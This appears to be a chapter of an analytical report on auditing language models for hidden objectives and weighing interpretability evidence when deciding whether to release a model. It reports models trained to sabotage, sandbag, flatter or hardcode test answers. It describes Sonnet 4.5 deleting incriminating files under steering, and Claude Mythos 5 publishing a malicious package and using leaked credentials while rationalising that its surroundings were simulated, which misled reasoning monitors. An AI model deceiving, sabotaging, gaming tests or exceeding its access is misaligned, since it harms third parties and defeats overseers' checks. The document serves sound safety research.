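A game with one model can't show how well a tool works on others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and they trained the models not to confess using two methods, one more effective than the other. An AI agent investigated each model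 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every attempt. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It was a black-box tool, in which a second model wrote varied openings and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

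| How the behaviour was planted and hidden | Average change with white-box tools | Black-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, weaker concealment | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% success with text continuation |
| Documents, stronger concealment | Down 3.5 points | 82.6% success with text continuation |
| Conversations, weaker concealment | Up 0.9 points, from 33.5% to 34.4% | Modest gains |
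| Conversations, stronger concealment | Down 3.8 points | No tool of any kind gained more than 2.1 points |

White-box tools did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this by chatting in only 1 of 16 attempts. The agent succeeded in 8 attempts with autoencoder features, but in 15 with two of the black-box tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often turned up relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. Its autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming formats, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Tools could also mislead the agent. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. The agent ran on Claude Haiku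 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence.

These success rates can't be used directly in the calculation for a clean result, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and so the trial provides no false-alarm rate. An agent that has to make ten guesses will also make ten about a harmless model. *Pando* (2026) warns that if questioning alone could have revealed a behaviour, a white-box tool may seem useful only because it led to better questions.

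False alarms can be a serious problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. At first they judged only one of five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones, though the sample was too small to give reliable rates.

An audit at Anthropic went better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor used them to identify all five models correctly within two hours. That is encouraging, but three saboteurs is a very small sample. An audit that caught only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in 20.

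The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. In some transcripts, the other two openly stated that they intended to sabotage. The agent flagged these transcripts individually but lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a summary. Anyone who reads that an audit found nothing should ask whether a person looked at the most suspicious individual results.

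### How planted objectives differ from natural ones

Researchers usually plant an objective through brief training on narrow material, which can leave unusually clear traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on random web text before and after such training and averaged the change in activations over the first few tokens. When they translated this average into words, it often revealed the subject of the training, even though the web text was unrelated. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary". An agent with access to these readings identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only prompt the model.

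Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but the model sometimes learned the planted behaviour less well. An objective that arose in ordinary training might leave no such trace, so there is reason to expect lower catch rates for real objectives than for planted ones.

But planting a quirk can also make a model harder to read. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how easily a planted quirk can be read depends strongly on the training method. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 models from that study and found that the training had damaged some of them. Models that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens (a correlation of 0.76). A natural objective in an undamaged model might therefore be easier to find with the logit lens than some planted ones.

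*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviours also help them find natural ones. Auditors have found some natural behaviours. For example, Anthropic's agents noticed that two copies of Claude Opus 4 in a long conversation very often began to express spiritual bliss. But nobody knows how many others the agents missed, so the catch rate for natural behaviours is unknown. A careful auditor would work out how much evidence a clean result provides at several catch rates, including some well below the rate measured on models with planted behaviours.

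### Nanda's argument against expecting reliability

In May 2025, shortly after Amodei's essay appeared, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability will probably not become a reliable way to find deceptive AI. He had once believed it was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a sophisticated deceptive model can give whatever answers people want to hear, but faking its internal thoughts seemed much harder.

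He came to think that people who reason this way take the weaknesses of behavioural tests seriously but assume that interpretability has none as serious. Interpretability tools lose information, and researchers who find no deceptive mechanism can't be sure they didn't just miss one. No one knows how much of a model they would have to understand to rule one out, whether 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent. These problems remain even if the model doesn't try to hide its thoughts.

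Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doesn't think behavioural methods can provide that either. A model may recognise a test or pretend to obey, so no number of good answers proves that it isn't deceptive. But he thinks people underrate clever behavioural tests. Testers can edit a model's chain of thought so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't being tested. They can also question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies, or set up a fake opportunity to misbehave.

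Nanda therefore recommends combining many imperfect methods, including interpretability, whose mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests. Combining methods helps much more when their mistakes differ. Suppose a model passes two audits, each with a catch rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If the audits' errors are independent, the chance that the model has a hidden objective falls from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. If both audits miss exactly the same objectives, the second adds almost nothing, and the chance stays above 2 per cent.

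### The case for expecting more

The AuditBench results so far don't support one plausible defence of white-box methods, which is that trials with planted objectives are unfair to them. Those who still expect high reliability can argue that companies put far more effort into making a product's answers sound friendly and honest than researchers put into disguising a planted objective. On this view, tricks that expose planted objectives may fail on commercial models, while the internals still contain the evidence because nobody has trained them to hide it. But when Sheshadri and colleagues used the stronger method to train models not to confess, white-box tools stopped helping too.

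A bolder reply is that auditors may not need to prove that a mechanism is absent. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part, and anything hidden in the remaining 0.1 per cent would have no effect. They would still have to show that the reduced model was useful, but they can test that.

Nanda agrees that this might work under a stricter definition of understanding than researchers use now. An autoencoder's reconstruction can carry unexplained information in the exact strengths of its features, so running the reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the unexplained part is gone. He also worries that many individually sensible rules could combine into something nobody foresaw. In the same debate, a sceptic estimated that no explanation so far accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it covered.

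That estimate is from 2025, and the optimists' best argument is that such figures can change quickly. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable, auditors could have AI agents work through all of them. Nanda himself makes an exception for this possibility, saying he can't predict what would happen if AI systems did the equivalent of thousands of years of expert interpretability research.

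Developers could test the optimists' claim on flaws that nobody planted. When they discover unexpected misbehaviour in a model, they could give that model and similar ones without the problem to auditors who haven't heard about it, and record how often the auditors find it with white-box tools. These trials would avoid the artificial traces of planting, but they could include only flaws that somebody had noticed by other means.

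## Weighing internal evidence when deciding whether to release a model

Developers must decide whether to release a model long before anyone can show that it contains nothing harmful. Anthropic has published internal evidence from an audit done before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and from a 2026 investigation of models that had broken into real computer systems. In both cases it also published behavioural results, so outsiders can judge how much the internal evidence added.

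### Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score

One test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release used 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11 per cent of them, and Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that more than 80 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the scenario looked like a test, and models that make such remarks rarely go on to do harm.

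Ignoring the answers in which the model mentioned its suspicions works only if a model always mentions them, so the researchers looked at the activations. Anthropic believes this was the first white-box audit of a leading language model before release.

Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. On the honeypots, the feature they labelled "fake or suspicious content" had strengthened most. They measured it on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the increase. Other changes were reassuring. For example, a feature associated with mystical and often harmful AI characters had weakened.

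The researchers also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an older model. For each possible next word, they calculated a new score:

amplified score = new model's score + α × (new model's score − old model's score)

If the new model gives a word a score of 2, the old model gives it 1, and α is 1, the amplified score is 3. The amplified model mentioned tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 already had a tendency to mention tests in some cases where it didn't mention them.

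To find out whether the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, the researchers steered it away from 14 directions. Ten were autoencoder features. For each of the other four, they took pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's.

| Test | Mentioned being tested, without steering | Misbehaved, without steering | Misbehaved, with steering | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
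|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Steering with ten random features at the same strength had a smaller effect on how often it mentioned them and caused no misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model could delete files that showed its own misconduct. Without steering, it refused and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from the idea of being tested, it deleted the files. The model may therefore have refused partly because it recognised the test, even though it did not say so.

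### What the steering results support

Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. When steering made the model misbehave, it mostly went along with harmful instructions, or with scenarios that nudged it towards harm, rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had strengthened, though it describes these experiments as "far from airtight".

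Anthropic also stresses that Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse under steering than Sonnet 4 did without it. On the honeypots, however, the worst result for Sonnet 4.5 was 8 or 9 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for Sonnet 4. A gap of two or three scenarios in 100 could easily be due to chance. The sabotage test is better evidence of improvement because the gap there was much larger.

The steering may also have done something other than suppress recognition of tests. A steering direction could have represented both that recognition and a tendency to behave well, although none of the prompt pairs mentioned good or bad behaviour. Or the steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. When the model deleted the files, it didn't discuss the decision, which is unusual even for models that misbehave without steering.

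The random features are a useful but incomplete check on this because they matched the strength of the chosen autoencoder features, while the directions from prompt pairs varied in strength. According to Google DeepMind, a prompt pair gave the best result, so that result may not have had a control of equal strength.

The researchers also checked whether the features predicted the model's behaviour when it wasn't being steered. They used 1,000 honeypot answers from an earlier version of the model that misbehaved more often. Among answers that didn't mention a test, four of the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance, so they explain little of the ordinary variation in behaviour.

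Google DeepMind's interpretability team goes further than the evidence supports when it writes that the tests had been measuring the model's awareness of evaluation instead of its alignment. In the financial crimes test, the model mentioned being tested only 10 per cent of the time and never misbehaved, with or without steering. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that the model improved in situations that could just as easily have come up in real use, where it had no way of knowing it was being tested.

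### Investigating a break-in

In 2026, Anthropic used internal evidence to investigate harm that had already happened. Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to access a security company's database.

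Anthropic first described three such incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic has since found a fourth incident and changed its mind about the cause. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model wrote.

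The later investigation of Mythos 5 combined several kinds of evidence:

| What the investigators did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems; during the incident, the model had done so about 1% of the time |
| Replayed a decision with stronger signs that the network was real | The model acknowledged more often that the target might be real (88% of replays, up from 11%), but went ahead about as often |
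| Told the model outright that it was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by its original route |
| Asked about harm, and described the question as private | It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise |
| Looked in the activations for words of doubt, such as "perhaps" | Found at 11.6% of positions where the model described a simulation, and at 8.2% in comparable text |
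| Translated the activations into sentences | For 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the sentences indicated that they were real |

The first four rows are behavioural tests, and they establish the main point without examining the model's internals. The model could recognise the evidence as real when it saw each piece separately, but explained it away during the task. Only an explicit statement stopped it from taking the original route.

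The internal evidence in the last two rows is weaker. Words of doubt were nearly three-quarters as common in the comparison text, so most of that signal would probably have appeared anyway. The translations come from natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into paragraphs of text that sometimes contain made-up details. The count of 44 has no comparison figure, so it is hard to know how often the tool would describe a model's surroundings as real when the model was actually in a simulation.

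Some translations also described the model as building a justification for carrying on. Anthropic points out that this could be innocent, since the model was writing an argument for carrying on and the tool may simply have described it. Anthropic considers the internal results inconclusive by themselves, but weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. It trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

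A second model, used only inside the company, shows why the size of a comparison group matters. In 225 of 300 answers it indicated that it would not attack a real target, but in 210 of those it carried on with its task anyway. The investigators found a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and none in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. If the comparison group was only the other 15 answers, this difference is weak evidence, because a signal with the same frequency would be absent from all 15 about half the time.

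### What the audits before release had missed

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and whose permitted scope contained no intended solution.

The company has since built such an exercise. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a separate replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the replication's results to real systems. Sonnet 4.5 posed a similar difficulty, but here recognising the simulation may make behaviour look worse than it would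 be in real use.

Written reasoning may not resolve such doubts. Anthropic tried new monitors that read the models' reasoning. The monitors caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Classifiers designed to detect hacking would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, including that one, but the models had been running without them, as is standard in such exercises.

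Lindsey also reports that a more recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A clean chain of thought is therefore now weaker evidence of what the model worked out, though this doesn't show that the model hides anything. The UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

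### What interpretability research should aim for

These cases bear on a dispute over whether researchers should try to understand models completely or use whatever partial understanding helps with a particular problem.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It was disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own. It says most existing methods struggle with the behaviours that matter most today, which involve large models, long chains of thought and agents using tools. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. It now thinks it would have learned much more by trying them on practical tasks.

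Google DeepMind's team recommends choosing a goal that matters for future AI, then finding a task on today's models that measures progress towards it. For example, the goal might be to stop models from behaving differently when tested, and the task might be to suppress that difference in one current model. The team's main example is Sonnet 4.5, where a direction from one pair of prompts worked better than autoencoder features, although the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model. The team also warns that such tasks can mislead, since a lie detector might do well on one by catching only models that write "I should lie now".

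In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda (2025) described another use for these skills. Suppose a developer catches a model putting a security vulnerability into monitoring code. The model may just have been confused, and people may not respond properly until somebody makes a rigorous case for what happened and why. The investigation of Mythos 5 was this kind of work.

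Leo Gao (2025), who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defends the aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, but together they may suggest a false picture. A proper debugger lets the programmer see many mistaken assumptions at once. Gao expects full understanding to matter most when different explanations fit the same behaviour, as they may if a model is scheming.

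Gao also argues that understanding is more likely to carry over to future models. Someone who fixes a model without knowing why the fix works can't tell when it will stop working. He accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. They could replace a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations and see how much its performance drops. Tigges and colleagues have since run this kind of test on single neurons. Gao says every current method scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has thought of, so researchers have to start with weaker ones and gradually make them stricter.

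Gao illustrates progress by comparing the Mary and John circuit with those in the weight-sparse models. The older circuit has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. The newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because his team built its models to be readable.

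A commenter on Gao's post replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question about it would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that made the answer wrong. The commenter had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of backup components like those in the Mary and John circuit. Another commenter defended the ambitious programme, arguing that pragmatic tools work only for a limited time because developers who use an internal signal to correct models also encourage models to hide it. This commenter thought a deeper understanding may be harder to evade.

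One critic of the pragmatic approach, commenting on Google DeepMind's post, argued that nobody can work out in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do so. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that interpretability methods must compete with black-box methods that don't have the same overhead, so the work that survives is whatever beats those methods, whether or not it produces understanding. It argues that natural language autoencoders fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

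Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic was moving towards nearer-term safety work, which puts it closer to Google DeepMind's position. His reasons include the concern about unwritten reasoning and the recent incidents. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its context drove the decision, and he thinks interpretability is a natural way to answer these questions. The team will still do basic science on how models think and generalise. OpenAI may be moving the other way. It has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on readable neurons.

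Google DeepMind's standard is more useful for a single release. The developer needs to know whether a finding improves the release decision, and steering Sonnet 4.5 did this without anything close to full understanding. Gao's argument matters more for the next model. Nobody knows why steering with some of the 14 directions caused misbehaviour and steering with others didn't, so the developer has to repeat the whole experiment for each model and has little warning of when the method will stop working.

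### A procedure for the decision

Anyone who presents internal evidence in favour of a release should be able to answer five questions:

1. What exactly is the safety claim? "The model is safe" is too broad to check. "The model's good test scores don't depend on its recognising the tests" is narrow enough to be shown false.
2. Which of the five steps from inspection to safety does the evidence support? A finding that supports one step leaves the others to be established in some other way.
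3. What would the best black-box method have shown? The developer should try one on the same problem, and count only what the internal method adds.
4. What did the search cover? The answer should include the parts of the model, the tools and the prompts.
5. What finding would have stopped the release? The developer should write this down before the audit starts. If no result could have changed the decision, the audit wasn't part of it.

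Setting a limit on misbehaviour before testing would settle arguments about whether the results justify a release. Suppose a developer steers a model and finds that it misbehaves in 8 per cent of honeypots. Without a limit, someone who wants to release it can point out that the old model misbehaved in 11 per cent, while someone who wants to delay can point out that the rate is above zero. The developer should also specify beforehand how many steering directions the researchers will try, since the worst of 50 results will usually look worse than the worst of 5.

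### Applying it to Sonnet 4.5

The audit supports the claim that Sonnet 4.5's better scores on these tests were partly genuine, but it can't support the claim that the model is safe.

The evidence mainly concerns the fourth step, predicting behaviour on untested inputs, because the researchers wanted to know whether good behaviour in tests would continue outside them. Steering also gives some support to the second step, since the features had roughly the effects their labels suggested. The evidence doesn't help with the fifth step, where somebody still has to judge whether 8 per cent in artificial scenarios, under steering, is acceptable.

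The simplest black-box baseline was to drop the answers that mentioned a test. This would have left fewer than 20 of the 100 honeypot scenarios. Even if the model behaved well in 20 out of 20 scenarios, its true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as 14 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range). Steering, the internal method, let the researchers use far more of the scenarios, so it improved on this baseline. More realistic tests would be a stronger baseline, and Anthropic concluded that it needs them.

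The researchers tried 14 directions, and their autoencoder covered one layer. They steered the model on 100 honeypots, 50 sabotage scenarios, the financial crimes test and 50 scenarios from an automated audit. Anthropic's wider alignment tests did not include images or conversations in languages other than English.

Anthropic writes that the testing in the system card informed its decision to release the model. But it explains that decision in terms of dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require, and doesn't name any white-box audit result that would have stopped the release. Capabilities were also decisive when the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the company did so because of the model's skill at hacking, not concerns about its alignment.

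Anthropic could have used the comparison with older models as a rule, deciding in advance not to release Sonnet 4.5 if steering away from any of the 14 directions made it misbehave more often than Sonnet 4. The final version would have passed, though only narrowly on the honeypots. The earlier version would have failed, because steering sometimes pushed its rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's. The rule could therefore have stopped a real candidate, but passing it would show only that the new model was no worse than one already on sale.
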